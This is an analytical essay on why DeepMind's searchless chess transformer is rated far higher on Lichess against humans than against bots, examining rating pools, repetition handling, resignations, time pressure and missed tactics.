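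Against opponents rated this far below the bot, a win adds about 0.2 points with K at 20, so the rating may still be rising when the games stop. Nezh-BOT's operator said that its rating had climbed continuously and would keep climbing if it met more strong players. The rating also depends on how well the formula predicts games that the favourite almost always wins. If weak players score 2% where the formula predicts 1%, a strong bot loses more than 100 points. They might just as well score less than predicted, because a bot doesn't get tired or careless when it is winning.

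Smurfs, undetected cheats and a slow climb would make the rating of 2895 against humans too low, while casual play would make it too high. There is no good reason to think it is hundreds of points too high, so the gap between the human and bot ratings more likely comes from the level of the bot pool.

### Whether games between engines stretch the scale

The two scales might differ by more than a constant. An engine's level of play varies less from game to game than a human's, so a small edge in skill may produce more consistent results between engines. The same difference in skill would then produce a larger rating difference among bots than among humans. One member of the Lichess forum argued for this reason, in the thread *this is the same stockfish we have here?*, that Stockfish's CCRL rating, then 3445, would probably be lower on a human scale, though no formula exists for the conversion.

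Draws have the opposite effect at the highest level, where they shrink rating gaps. The Stockfish FAQ gives the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. The victory is convincing, but the score of 58.5% corresponds to a lead of only about 60 rating points.

Kaufman, a grandmaster who has worked on the engine Komodo, had expected human ratings to be noticeably more compressed than engine ratings. His tests made him less sure. MiniHuman's Lichess rating of 2433 converts to about 2212 on the FIDE scale, using a formula from the same discussion:

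FIDE rating = 181 + 0.83458 × Lichess blitz rating

Kaufman and his colleagues also ran the program against engines under CCRL blitz conditions, where it rated 2233. Another member estimated Nezh-BOT's FIDE equivalent at 2846 from 20 games against titled humans. Its operator's private tests against engines suggested a CCRL rating of 2800 to 2900. The two programs are therefore about 630 points apart on the human scale and about 620 on the engine scale, so these figures show no sign that one scale is stretched relative to the other. Kaufman cautioned that the margin of error for Nezh-BOT is huge because it conceded only one draw in the 20 games.

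Stretching alone, without a shift, could hardly explain the gap between the network's ratings of 2895 against humans and 2299 against bots. The two scales would have to agree at some higher rating and move apart below it. If they agreed at 3500, for instance, rating differences among bots would have to be about twice as large as those among humans. But Zabulionis found a large mismatch among the strongest bots, where this explanation would require the scales to agree.

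### Programs with ratings on both sides

Ideally, another program would have separate Lichess ratings against humans and against bots, as DeepMind's network does, but the three most obvious candidates do not.

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) introduced Maia, a family of networks trained to predict the moves of human players at particular rating levels. In December 2021, the versions trained on players rated around 1100, 1500 and 1900 had Lichess blitz ratings of 1458, 1654 and 1774. The differences between the training levels and Maia's ratings can't be read as an offset between ratings earned against humans and against bots. The training levels are the ratings of the players Maia imitates, and a program that always plays the most likely human move may avoid many of the blunders that individuals make. Maia's Lichess ratings also combine results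 against humans and bots.

GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct's only rating, 1755, comes mostly from games against bots. Weakened versions of Stockfish have ratings from games between engines. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) lists these as about 1320 for level 0 and 2204 for level 5. The paper treats them as approximate, since they depend on the hardware and the time limit, and there is no equally careful set of ratings from games against humans.

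The ratings can be compared indirectly through the CCRL blitz scale, which the forum members used as a common measure of engine strength. The Lichess ratings in the table date from December 2021. Zahak is a conventional chess engine that uses search, and Sherwany supplied its figures.

| Program | Opponents on Lichess | Lichess blitz rating | CCRL blitz rating | Lichess minus CCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
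| MiniHuman | almost all humans | 2433 | 2233 | +200 |
| Nezh-BOT | almost all humans | 2911 | 2800 to 2900 (estimate) | +11 to +111 |
| Zahak | mostly bots | about 2400 | 3270 | −870 |

Zahak was about 400 points stronger than Nezh-BOT on the CCRL scale, but its Lichess rating was about 500 points lower. If Zahak had played only humans, it should have done at least as well as Nezh-BOT and reached 2900 or more. The gap between its human and bot ratings would then have been at least 500 points, and over 900 if its whole CCRL advantage had held against humans. An engine that uses search could therefore show a gap as large as the searchless network's.

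Nezh-BOT's CCRL figure is the least reliable, because it is an estimate by the person who ran the bot. The bot pool may also have changed before DeepMind's runs. Sherwany put most Stockfish bots at around 2600 in 2021, and Ruoss and colleagues' 1.5-second Stockfish 16 was rated 2940. Stockfish improved in between, but probably not by 340 points, so bot ratings in general may have risen by 200 or 300 points. Subtracting that rise from Zahak's figures leaves a gap of roughly 200 to 700 points for a search engine at the time of DeepMind's experiment.

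A program called simpleEval, which combines Stockfish's search with an evaluation that does little more than count pieces, provides similar evidence. Its Lichess blitz rating was 2157, but Kaufman thought its results against humans, including an 18–0 score against a fairly strong player, suggested a rating of over 3000. The apparent gap of more than 800 points is only a rough impression, because most of the games against humans were faster than blitz, some opponents had cheated, and nobody counted how many of its rated blitz games were against bots.

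Leela without search is a closer comparison to DeepMind's network. Sadler estimated that Leela, limited to one evaluation per move, would be rated 2450 to 2550 over the board, which the conversion formula turns into a Lichess blitz rating of about 2720 to 2840. Ruoss and colleagues ran a policy-only version of Leela against bots on Lichess, where it was rated 2224 after 37 games. That is about 500 to 600 points lower, although the two versions used different networks and Sadler considered his estimate unreliable. The result doesn't show whether the gap comes from a shift in scale or a weakness common to searchless play, but it suggests that the gap isn't specific to DeepMind's training method.

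### Rating the oracle against humans

The oracle was rated 2713 against bots, lower than the network's 2895 against humans, yet the oracle finished 412 points above the network in the final version of DeepMind's tournament. Rating the oracle against humans too would show how much of the gap between the network's ratings against humans and against bots is due to a difference in scale.

Let b be the number of points that any program gains when it switches from bots to humans, and let d be the additional gain that comes from the network's own way of playing. The network's two ratings give

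b + d = 596

If the oracle's style gives it no special advantage against either group, its rating against humans, H, would be 2713 + b. Substituting 596 − d for b gives

d = 3309 − H

| Oracle's rating against humans (H) | Shift in scale (b) | Due to the network's play (d) |
|---|---|---|
| 3309 | 596 | 0 |
| 3109 | 396 | 200 |
| 2909 | 196 | 400 |
| 2713 | 0 | 596 |

A rating near 3309 would mean that the shift in scale explains the whole gap. A lower rating would mean that part of the gap comes from a real difference in play, because the network does unusually well against people or unusually badly against engines.

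The bottom row is very unlikely. Without any shift, the oracle would be only about as good at blitz as a strong grandmaster. The oracle is Stockfish 16 with about a second and a half per move, and the Stockfish project considers its engine so far ahead of humans that the difference can hardly be measured. If the oracle scored 90% against grandmasters with Lichess ratings of 2800, its own rating would be about 3180. The shift would then be about 470 points, leaving around 130 points of the gap to be explained by the network's play. At 95%, the oracle's rating would be about 3310, and the shift would account for the whole gap. An even higher score would imply a shift larger than the gap, so the network would do worse against humans than its bot rating and the shift predict.

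This calculation assumes that the shift is the same for both programs. Zabulionis's graph suggests that it may be larger for stronger bots. If so, the oracle's human rating would overstate the network's share. The result also depends on whether the scale is stretched. If rating differences were 20% larger among bots than among humans, the oracle's 414-point lead on Lichess would shrink to 345 points, and the oracle would be rated 3240 against people if the scale caused the entire gap.

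An experimenter could avoid both problems by limiting an engine's search until its rating against bots was about 2299, then having it play only humans under the same conditions as the network. If the network's two ratings differ only because the scales differ, the engine should also reach about 2895 against humans. Any shortfall would come from the way the network plays. The engine would also lose and draw more games against humans than the oracle does, so its rating would settle sooner. The main drawback is the time required, which was the reason Ruoss and colleagues gave for rating only their largest network against people.

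## Repetitions, unfinished wins, resignations and the clock

Many humans resign once they are clearly losing, while many bots play on until checkmate. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that this explains part of the 596-point gap between their network's ratings against humans and against bots, because the network sometimes fails to convert winning positions. It can't anticipate draws by repetition, and nothing leads it to choose a quick win over a slow one. Humans also run short of time in blitz, which the network never does.

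### Draws by repetition

A player can claim a draw when the same position occurs for the third time. Because the network doesn't see earlier positions, it may repeat moves in a winning position and let the opponent claim a draw. The fifty-move rule, which allows a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, is less of a problem because a counter in the input tracks those moves.

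More training of the same kind would not help, because the labels also ignore repetition. Stockfish evaluated each position separately, so a position has the same label whether it has occurred once or twice before. Ruoss and colleagues say that fixing this requires either a hand-written rule or extra information in the input and the training data.

Before each move, the program checks whether the network's move would complete a threefold repetition, and if so, it sets that move's win percentage to 50%. The network then plays a different move if it is winning, but takes the draw if it is losing, because 50% is better than the alternatives.

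The rule covers only repetitions that the network's own move completes. Suppose the network is a rook ahead and is to move in position A. It gives check with the rook, the enemy king steps aside, the rook goes back and the king returns, restoring position A. If both sides repeat these moves, the king's return produces position A for the third time. No position that followed one of the network's moves has yet occurred three times, so the program hasn't intervened, and the opponent can claim a draw. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that the network can't plan ahead to avoid being forced into a repetition.

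Goldberg points out that a strong player who knew about this weakness could use it to escape a lost position. In *Skepticism About DeepMind's "Grandmaster-Level" Chess Without Search*, Arjun Panickssery considers the problem minor, since a program can play at grandmaster level without accounting for the rule if its opponents don't exploit the weakness.

The fault probably lowers the network's rating only slightly against opponents who aren't looking for it. In the computer chess forum thread *Draw by repetition*, one member writes that handling repeated positions correctly brings no measurable gain in matches between engines, because it matters too rarely. This is only indirect evidence about the network, since an engine that searches can still detect repetitions in the lines it examines.

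Networks that receive earlier positions as input avoid part of the problem. AlphaZero has access to the game history, and Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, supplied the preceding moves when they tested a recent Leela network without search. ChessCoach's network, according to its *Technical explanation*, uses the previous seven positions. That is enough to show that a position has just been repeated, but not that it has occurred three times. Even in the shortest threefold repetition, the first occurrence is eight moves back (counting each side's moves separately), one more than the network receives.

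### Wins that take too long

The training labels give every forced checkmate 100%, so a mate in one and a mate in twenty look equally good to the network. Ruoss and colleagues give an example from a game between their 9M network, playing White, and a human rated 2145. One knight check would have forced mate in three, but the network chose a different knight check, which led to mate in five, because both moves fell into the highest bin.

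A mate in five still wins if the network plays it through, but the network stores no plan between turns, so it may start a different winning line each turn. Ruoss and colleagues describe the result as playing "somewhat randomly". From the sixth move on, the network always plays its top choice, so the apparent randomness comes from tiny differences between its forecasts for each move, which have little to do with how quickly the move wins.

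Goldberg gives the example of two rooks against a lone king. Almost every rook move keeps the position winning, so the network could move its rooks around aimlessly until the game is drawn under the fifty-move rule. He thinks no grandmaster would do this. Simple bots on Lichess have drawn this way even with an extra queen.

Goldberg thinks the network has no notion of a plan. A commenter on his essay replied that it doesn't need one, because a player can deliver the two-rook checkmate by reacting to each position with a fixed pattern, and a transformer could learn the same patterns. The commenter is probably right that a transformer could learn them, but it would need training labels that reward progress towards mate, and this network's labels don't.

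*On the Road to Perfection?* (2021), a study of Leela's endgame play, describes an extra network output that Leela's developers trained to predict how many moves remain in the game. This estimate could help a program finish won games, because the program can pick the faster of two wins even when it rates both as certain.

Delay is dangerous because every extra move is another opportunity for a mistake. If the network has a probability p of throwing away the win on each move, the probability that it does so at least once in n moves is

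1 − (1 − p)^n

The table uses invented error rates. It compares an opponent who resigns after five more moves with opponents who play on for longer.

| Chance of spoiling the win per move | Over 5 moves | Over 30 moves | Over 50 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 3% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 2.5% | 14% | 22% |
| 1% | 5% | 26% | 39% |

Real error rates vary with the position. Miłosz and colleagues tested the Leela network on thousands of forced mates and counted one as solved only if every move the network chose preserved a forced mate. It solved 99.9% of the mates in one, 92.6% of the mates in three and 58.0% of the mates in five. If its error rate on every move had been the same as on mates in one, it would have solved over 99% of the mates in five, so the longer mates must also contain harder moves. Passing over a mate in three for a mate in five may therefore add more risk than two extra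 moves would at a constant error rate. However, these positions came from puzzles, and a player who misses a forced mate often still has a winning position.

### Letting Stockfish finish

To prevent some of these failures, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish take over in overwhelmingly won positions. If the network rates its top five moves all above 99%, the program checks this with Stockfish. If Stockfish's evaluation confirms it, the program plays whichever of the five Stockfish rates highest. Stockfish can distinguish a short mate from a long one, so its successive choices are more likely to form a consistent plan.

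The player that earned the two Lichess ratings was therefore not entirely searchless, as Goldberg objects. This weakens the paper's claim only to a limited extent, because the network has to reach an overwhelming position by itself, and Stockfish chooses only among moves that the network already rates as winning. But ratings depend on finished games, and Stockfish helped finish games behind both the 2895 and the 2299. The network alone would probably be rated somewhat lower against both humans and bots.

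We don't know how much lower, because Ruoss and colleagues don't say how often Stockfish took over. Leaving out the games where it did would not give a fair estimate, since nearly all of them must have been wins. To get one, the team would have to play new games with the workaround switched off.

The 99% threshold for Stockfish to take over corresponds to a 12.5-pawn advantage by the paper's conversion formula. A nine-pawn advantage, roughly the value of a queen, gives only 96.5%. The network's forecast also has to put almost all its probability on a win. If it gives a 2% chance that a move leads to an even position, the move's expected value falls below 99% even if the rest of the forecast is in the top bin. And if only three moves in a position keep the win, the network has to choose among them without Stockfish's help.

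### Opponents who resign and opponents who play on

If a human resigns when the network is a rook ahead, the game ends long before Stockfish would take over, because a rook is worth about five pawns, which converts to a win percentage of 86%. Against a bot that plays on, the network has to increase its advantage from five pawns to more than twelve on its own.

This complicates the suggestion by Ruoss and colleagues that bots expose the network's indecision by refusing to resign. Between 86% and 99%, the labels still distinguish better moves from worse ones, so the network has some guidance. Above 99%, where the labels are nearly useless, Stockfish often takes over. Most of the harm from indecision should therefore occur in positions that the workaround misses, such as those where two or three moves win and the rest don't. Elsewhere, a bot's refusal to resign mainly gives the network more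 chances to make an ordinary blunder.

The seven games printed in the paper are weak evidence that humans resign. The network's five wins all end before checkmate, while its one loss ends in checkmate. But the team chose the games to illustrate the network's style, and some opponents may have run out of time instead of resigning.

Nobody has published the share of games that either fault affected. Unfinished wins could still explain only a limited part of the gap on the bot side, because turning a win into a draw loses the network half a point. The table shows how much higher the network's rating against bots would have been if it had converted those wins, depending on its actual score, which the paper doesn't report.

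| Share of games in which a win became a draw | Rating loss at a 50% score | Rating loss at a 75% score |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17 | 24 |
| 10% | 35 | 50 |
| 20% | 70 | 110 |

The network would have had to turn wins into draws in about 94% of its games to lose 596 points this way and end up with a 50% score. That is impossible, partly because it also lost games. Ruoss and colleagues attribute most of its losses against bots to a single tactical blunder.

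Resignations may matter more for the rating against humans. The network won nearly all of those games, and at such high scores a few draws lower the rating considerably. If it scored 99%, but 2% of the games would have been draws had its opponents not resigned, its score without resignations would have been 98% and its rating about 120 points lower. With 4%, the loss would be about 190 points. The difference in how humans and bots finish games could plausibly account for some tens of points of the gap, and perhaps for one or two hundred if the network turns won positions into draws more often than the Stockfish workaround would suggest.

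An experimenter could test this without human players. The network would play a long series of games against engines, and the experimenter would record each game's actual result and the result it would have had if the opponent had resigned as soon as Stockfish evaluated the network as five pawns ahead. The difference between the ratings calculated from the two sets of results would measure the effect of resignation against those opponents.

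### Time pressure

The network takes about 57 milliseconds per move, or less than four seconds for a 60-move game. A human with three minutes for the same game has an average of three seconds per move, and usually much less towards the end, when a hurried blunder can lose a good position.

Human blitz ratings already reflect time pressure, but mostly from games in which both players were short of time. Against the network, only the human runs short, so humans should score somewhat worse than their ratings predict, which raises the network's rating. Games against bots don't have this effect, because bots seldom run short of time and don't panic when they do.

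Any fast bot has this advantage over humans, with or without search. Time pressure would also raise the oracle's rating if it played only humans, so this part of the gap would reflect a shift between the rating scales rather than something specific to the network.

The clock also makes the network's slow wins safer against humans, because a human who refuses to resign may run out of time before the network makes a mistake. The network does not choose moves to bring this about, since its training data contained no information about clocks. In the one drawn game that Ruoss and colleagues printed, it had a rook against a lone bishop after 133 moves and gave the rook away, which made the draw immediate. That ending is normally a draw with correct play, so Stockfish's evaluation gives little reason to keep the rook. A human opponent short of time might have made a mistake if the network had played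 on.

### Longer games

Extra time helps humans and search engines but not the network. A commenter on Panickssery's post noted that any claim about its strength is therefore a claim about blitz. The network's results against humans should get worse as time controls get longer.

Giving Stockfish more time to produce each training label didn't clearly help either. Ruoss and colleagues trained small networks on labels that took Stockfish 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.5 seconds each. The networks solved 84.0%, 85.4%, 84.3% and 83.3% of a set of chess puzzles, respectively.

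Nobody has measured how much strength a searchless network loses against humans in slow games. According to Miłosz and colleagues, no searchless network of this kind has been tested at classical time controls, which give each player an hour or more. They say the only evidence from games against humans is blitz on Lichess and a five-game exhibition against a player rated 2100, and they avoid the word "grandmaster" for this reason. They omit Sadler's 101 games against Leela without search, which he didn't consider a reliable measure of its rating. Ruoss and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't test their network under official tournament conditions.

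A useful experiment would have humans play both the network and a search engine limited to a fixed number of positions per move, in blitz and classical games. Neither program would benefit from extra time. If both programs' ratings fell by the same amount from blitz to classical, it would be because humans play better with more time. If the network's rating fell further, the extra time would also be helping humans spot mistakes typical of searchless play.

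A commenter on Goldberg's essay proposed the opposite test, in which top human players get about one second per move and have to rely on instinct, and predicted that they would still play at grandmaster level. If so, time pressure would explain little of the network's success against the strongest humans, though it could still matter against the weaker players who were probably most of its opponents.

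## Missed tactics and the opponents who punish them

The network may do worse against bots than against humans because it misses short tactics that bots punish more reliably. Ruoss and colleagues asked chess players of national master strength and above to review its games. In most of its losses to bots, the reviewers blamed a single tactical blunder that the opponent refuted.

Missed tactics can explain part of the 596-point gap only if the network makes refutable errors in a sizable share of its games and bots punish those errors more often than humans with the same rating do. The reviewers' account supports the first condition but doesn't test the second.

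### A blunder and an unsound sacrifice

Ruoss and colleagues give an example of a decisive blunder from a game in which the network played Black. After White's 21st move, material was equal and White had an undefended pawn on h3. The network took it with a bishop (21...Bxh3). White replied 22.g4, advancing the pawn that had stood between White's queen on f3 and the bishop. The advance exposed the bishop to the queen and blocked the diagonal along which the bishop had come, and White guarded every other square the bishop could reach. White took the bishop on the next move, and after a further exchange of pawns Black had gained only one pawn for the bishop. The players exchanged queens on move 26, and White gave checkmate on move 61.

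This is almost the same mistake as in the invented example, where a queen captures a pawn and gets trapped. An engine can find it by searching four half-moves (single moves by one side) ahead: the capture on h3, the pawn advance, any reply by Black and the capture of the bishop. Even a weak engine that uses search looks that far ahead.

The paper is unclear about whether a bot or a human found 22.g4. Its text uses the game to illustrate losses to bots, but the figure caption describes the opponents as human. If White was human, the game is one of the network's few known losses to a person and shows that people also find some of these refutations.

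In another game, the network played White and made an error that its opponent didn't punish. On move 11 it gave up a knight for the pawn on f7, next to Black's king, and then traded a bishop for a knight to draw the king to the middle of the board. On move 15 it gave up a pawn too, which left it a full piece behind. Stockfish evaluates the sacrifice as unsound. Black could have kept a lasting advantage only by defending precisely.

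The reviewers identified Black's 17th move, bishop from f8 to g7, as the blunder. The bishop had been shielding the king along the back row. White moved its own bishop off the d-file, so the rook behind it attacked Black's queen. The queen left to capture a pawn, the rook reached the back row with check, and two moves later it captured a rook in the corner. Black took White's other rook in return but was facing checkmate on the next move when the game ended.

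A strong engine would probably have found the defence and won with the extra piece. The network's move can therefore win against one opponent and lose against another, although the network calculated no better in the game it won. Its wins against humans may contain many such errors, which nobody would notice without checking the games with an engine.

A third game suggests that the network's evaluation sometimes reflects a mistake only after the move has been played. Playing Black, the network strongly favoured capturing a knight with a rook on move 18 and rated its own position as better. Stockfish and the reviewers both rated White's position as better, and by its next move the network did too. Looking one full move ahead with the same network might have been enough to reject the capture.

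Ruoss and colleagues call the reviewers' analysis "preliminary (but thorough)" and anecdotal, and they don't report how many losses the reviewers examined or how many came from a single blunder. The analysis also has no comparison group. Most losses to a strong engine probably contain a move that an analyst can identify as the decisive mistake, whoever the loser is. If human players rated 2300 also lose to bots through single blunders, such losses don't distinguish the network from them.

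### A model of unpunished errors

Suppose the network makes a refutable error with probability p on each move, and its opponent finds the refutation with probability r. The chance that the network gets through n moves without a punished error is

(1 − pr)^n

If the network makes an error on 1% of its moves and a game lasts 40 moves, its chance of finishing the game without a punished error is 67% against an opponent who finds every refutation and 89% against one who finds 30% of them. These numbers are illustrative, not measured. The table extends the example and converts the results into rating points by assuming that the network loses every game with a punished error and wins every other game.

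| Share of errors the opponent refutes | Games without a punished error | Network's rating advantage over the first row |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 67% | 0 |
| 50% | 82% | 139 |
| 30% | 89% | 235 |
| 10% | 96% | 433 |
| 4% | 98% | 595 |

In this model, missed tactics would explain the whole gap only if bots refuted every error and equally rated humans refuted just one in 25. If humans refuted three in ten, missed tactics would account for a little over 200 points.

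The result depends much more on the ratio between the two refutation rates than on how often the network errs. When errors are rare, the rating gap approaches

400 × log₁₀(bots' refutation rate / humans' refutation rate)

With rates of 100% and 30%, the gap is 209 points. Raising the error rate to 3% per move increases it only to 295 points, even though the network would then lose 70% of its games against the perfect refuter. Frequent blunders alone are therefore not enough to explain the gap.

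In games against bots, the network's error rate is plausibly about 1% per move. The share of these games it lost is unpublished, but if it was between 25% and 40%, and every loss came from a single error that the bot punished, the error rate would be 0.7% to 1.3%.

The same error rate fits the network's results against humans poorly. If the network made a refutable error on 1% of its moves and its opponents punished 30% of those errors, it would lose about 41 of 365 games, assuming 40 moves per game. Members of the DeepMind team reported only two losses. At that error rate, the network would have made about 146 refutable errors, and its opponents would have turned only two of them into wins.

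One reason is that most human opponents were probably rated far below the network. They would find fewer refutations than an equal opponent, and after winning a piece they would still have to win the game, often with little time left. The network may also make fewer errors against weaker players, because they create fewer difficult problems and their games end sooner. The model treats every punished error as a loss and uses the same error rate against everyone, so it leaves out both effects.

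Because of these complications, the network's record against humans is a poor guide to how humans with the same rating would do against it. An opponent rated 700 points lower will usually lose whether or not the network blunders, and the rating formula already accounts for that.

### Puzzle accuracy and the refutation rate

Nobody has published p or r for the network. Chess puzzles are the nearest substitute. A puzzle is a position, usually from a real game, in which the solver must find a sequence of strong moves for one side. The test supplies the opponent's replies, and a program solves the puzzle only if every move it chooses is correct, though alternative checkmates are usually accepted.

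Ruoss and colleagues used 10,000 Lichess puzzles, rated from 399 to 2867 in difficulty, and grouped the results into 200-point bands. Stockfish was the most accurate in every band and the 270M network came second, well ahead of AlphaZero's value network and GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. Only 1.33% of the starting positions also appeared in the training data, so memorized positions can explain very little of this result.

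Overall, the network solved 93.5% of puzzles in the first version of the paper and 95.4% in the final one. In *Chessformer* (2026), Monroe, Eilender and colleagues retested the released network and measured 94.2%, with a margin of 0.5 points. Sample size may explain part of the variation, because the first version used only 1,000 puzzles for many of its results.

These scores show that the network can play some tactics correctly. In one game against a human rated 2145, it sacrificed two pawns, and White's bishop could not then stop both of the network's remaining passed pawns from promoting. Stockfish rated its play as good. The missing-calculation explanation requires only that the network misses some tactics that a search would find.

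Miłosz and colleagues report more detailed figures for the Leela transformer, a stronger searchless network. It solved 93.9% of 100,000 randomly chosen puzzles but only 60.0% of 20,000 puzzles rated 2400 or higher. The larger set contained 231,739 positions in which the network had to move, and it chose a wrong move in 6,840, or about 3%. This is the nearest figure we have to an error rate per move, but it isn't an estimate of p, because every puzzle position contains a tactic, unlike many positions in a game, and a wrong puzzle move may miss a win without losing anything.

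Puzzle ratings also give a rough idea of how often humans might find refutations. Lichess calculates them from people's success rates, much as it rates players. The puzzles that Leela's network failed had an average rating of 2190. By Elo's formula, a person with a puzzle rating of 1800 would solve a puzzle of that difficulty about 10% of the time, compared with 25% for a person rated 2000 and 51% for one rated 2200. Stockfish solves over 99% of the puzzles in DeepMind's set, so it would probably find nearly every refutation.

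If the network's blunders allow tactics of similar difficulty, it is reasonable to guess that a good player would refute 30% of them. That may be too high for blitz, because people solving puzzles know there is a tactic to find and have no clock running. It may be too low if many blunders are as simple as 21...Bxh3. People's puzzle ratings can differ considerably from their blitz ratings, so these percentages can't be matched to particular opponents on Lichess.

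### Longer mates

Forced checkmates allow a cleaner test because their length is known exactly. Miłosz and colleagues tested Leela's network on 20,000 positions for each mate length from one to four moves, and on all 4,465 Lichess puzzles with a forced mate in exactly five. The shorter mates came from a collection that Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) assembled in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. The network used policy play and had to get every move right.

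The table's last column estimates how often the network finds the first move. This estimate assumes that the position after that move is as hard as the average position in the next shorter group.

| Length of forced mate | Positions solved | Estimated chance of finding the first move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 move | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 moves | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| 3 moves | 92.6% | 93.7% |
| 4 moves | 77.2% | 83.3% |
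| 5 moves | 58.0% | 75.2% |

The first move gets harder for the network to find as the mate gets longer, which is what we would expect if it misses tactics because it doesn't calculate. The network uses the same amount of computation on every position, while a search engine can keep extending a forcing line until it reaches checkmate. A mate in five takes nine half-moves, and Stockfish routinely searches much deeper than that.

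Without search, a network can miss even a mate in one. Lin and colleagues examined a position in which White could checkmate immediately by capturing on h7 with the queen. Leela's network gave that move a probability of 28.8% but gave 35.8% to a pawn capture with check, so it would have missed the mate in policy play. By intervening in the network's internal calculations, the team traced the error to the network overestimating a defence involving a pawn on g2.

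In 71% of the puzzle positions that Leela's network got wrong, the correct move was its second choice. Checking the top two moves could therefore correct many of the errors, if the check evaluated both moves accurately. Monroe and colleagues found that the same type of network solved 93.5% of DeepMind's puzzles in policy play and 97.2% in value play, so it failed less than half as often in value play.

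The mate results from Leela's policy don't apply directly to the 270M network, because it already uses value play. They show that a very strong searchless network can play the shortest tactics almost perfectly and still miss many longer ones, but not how often such tactics decide its games.

### Puzzle accuracy and playing strength

Searchless networks that solve more puzzles also win more games when the differences in skill are large, but the relationship is much weaker between networks with similar puzzle scores. It should be stronger if missed tactics are the main limit on searchless play.

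Monroe and colleagues tested seven searchless players on DeepMind's 10,000 puzzles and had each pair play 200 games. They set the 270M network's rating at 2299 to match DeepMind's scale. The Leela transformer in the table has 191 million parameters, and the older Leela network is convolutional and has 195 million.

| Network | Method | Puzzles solved | Tournament rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela transformer | value play | 97.2% | 2466 |
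| DeepMind 270M | value play | 94.2% | 2299 |
| Leela transformer | policy play | 93.5% | 2374 |
| DeepMind 136M | value play | 92.7% | 2257 |
| Older Leela network | value play | 92.5% | 2168 |
| DeepMind 9M | value play | 86.2% | 2044 |
| Older Leela network | policy play | 82.1% | 2096 |

The Leela transformer in policy play solved slightly fewer puzzles than the 270M network but was rated 75 points higher. The older Leela network in policy play was also rated higher than the 9M network, although its puzzle accuracy was 4 percentage points lower. Each rating has a margin of about 40 points, so these reversals are only suggestive. Monroe and colleagues note that accuracy on this puzzle set is approaching its ceiling, which leaves little room to distinguish the best networks.

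DeepMind's own results show a larger mismatch between puzzle scores and playing strength. In the final version of the paper, the 270M network solved 95.4% of puzzles and AlphaZero with its full search solved 95.6%. In the tournament, AlphaZero was rated 2470 and the network 2299, which implies an expected score of about 73% for AlphaZero against the network. Search evidently helped AlphaZero in ways that its puzzle score doesn't reflect, perhaps by catching mistakes in ordinary positions. The two programs also differ in their networks and training, which may account for some of the rating gap.

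The clearest evidence comes from a control experiment by Miłosz and colleagues. They trained Leela's transformer further on the solutions to Lichess puzzles, excluding all the puzzles they planned to use for testing. This training lasted 2,000 steps, the same as for the versions they trained through self-play.

| | Before puzzle training | After puzzle training |
|---|---|---|
| All puzzles | 93.9% | 96.8% |
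| Puzzles rated 2400 or higher | 60.0% | 68.0% |
| Rating relative to the original | 0 | −258 |

The gain in puzzle accuracy was by far the largest in the study, yet the network became much weaker. In 1,000 games against the original, it won 169, drew 101 and lost 730. Both versions played without search. The games started from slightly unbalanced openings, and each version played both sides.

Miłosz and colleagues attribute the collapse to the difference between puzzle positions and the positions the network reaches in its own games. Every puzzle in the training set has a decisive move. A network trained only on such positions may come to favour forcing moves everywhere, including in quiet positions where a sacrifice loses a piece for nothing. That would make it better at finding tactics but also more likely to blunder. The study doesn't report how often the puzzle-trained network blundered,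 so this explanation is a plausible guess.

Another version in the study shows an even wider gap between puzzle solving and playing strength. The team trained it through self-play with a very strong reward for spreading probability over many moves. It still solved 83.1% of DeepMind's puzzles but lost 933 of 1,000 games to the original network.

Tactical errors may still explain why the 270M network loses to bots, but a puzzle score of 94% or 95% doesn't measure how often the network makes them.

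### Why avoiding a tactic is harder

A puzzle solver has to recognize one move, which is usually much better than the rest, while a player in an ordinary position has to recognize every tempting blunder, because a single one can lose the game.

Value play makes this harder, because the program chooses the highest of about 30 uncertain evaluations. Suppose, as an illustration, that 25 of the legal moves are bad and the network has a one-in-a-thousand chance of rating each one above all the good moves. It would play a bad move about 2.5% of the time, or about once in a 40-move game. The same problem affects any program that picks the highest of many imperfect estimates.

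Avoiding a tactic also requires looking one half-move further ahead than carrying it out. A player giving mate in two has to foresee three half-moves (the first move, the reply and the mate), but the opponent has to foresee four to avoid it, starting with their own mistake. In the bishop game, White needed to see that 22.g4 trapped the bishop, while the network had to anticipate 22.g4 before the bishop moved.

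Missing a tactic and allowing one also have different consequences. A player who misses a winning tactic often keeps a playable position and may get another chance, but a player who allows one may lose a piece at once. Two networks that solve the same share of puzzles could therefore have very different results in games if one tends to miss tactics and the other tends to allow them.

### Tactical losses in an underrated bot pool

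The model's low rating against bots doesn't by itself show that its tactics are poor. In the forum thread *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (Vinvin, 2024), which discusses DeepMind's paper, one member attributed the rating of about 2300 to tactical errors. Another, Adam Kulju, replied that the engine Polaris was rated about 3000 on the CCRL scale but only 2400 on Lichess, where it played other engines. He therefore considered a large gap between human and engine ratings "entirely normal".

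Polaris uses search, so it should rarely fall for a tactic four half-moves long, yet it was rated only about 100 points above DeepMind's network. This is consistent with the evidence from Zahak that strong search engines can have modest ratings in the Lichess bot pool. But the comparison doesn't directly measure a gap between human and bot opponents, because Kulju gave no rating for Polaris against humans.

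If bots on Lichess are underrated, a bot rated 2300 may be much stronger overall than a human rated 2300, and it would find more refutations for that reason alone. Reviewers would then see the network losing through tactical blunders, as they reported, but its rating against bots would be low because the bots are underrated. A human as strong as the bot would beat the network just as often.

Missed tactics explain an additional part of the gap only if bots are better at punishing them than their overall strength would suggest. This is plausible, since even an engine with crude positional judgement can calculate short sequences reliably, while equally strong humans judge positions better but overlook more tactics. However, adding 200 or 300 points for missed tactics to the full estimated difference between the pools could count the same effect twice.

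Researchers could measure the missing rates by having the public version of the network play both search engines and Maia, a family of networks that imitates human moves at different skill levels. They would then use Stockfish to find the network's refutable errors in every game and record whether the opponent's next move refuted each one. Comparing opponents that score equally well against a common set of other players would show whether engines punish more errors than human-like players of the same strength. Because Maia is only a substitute for people, a smaller set of games against human volunteers would have to confirm the result.

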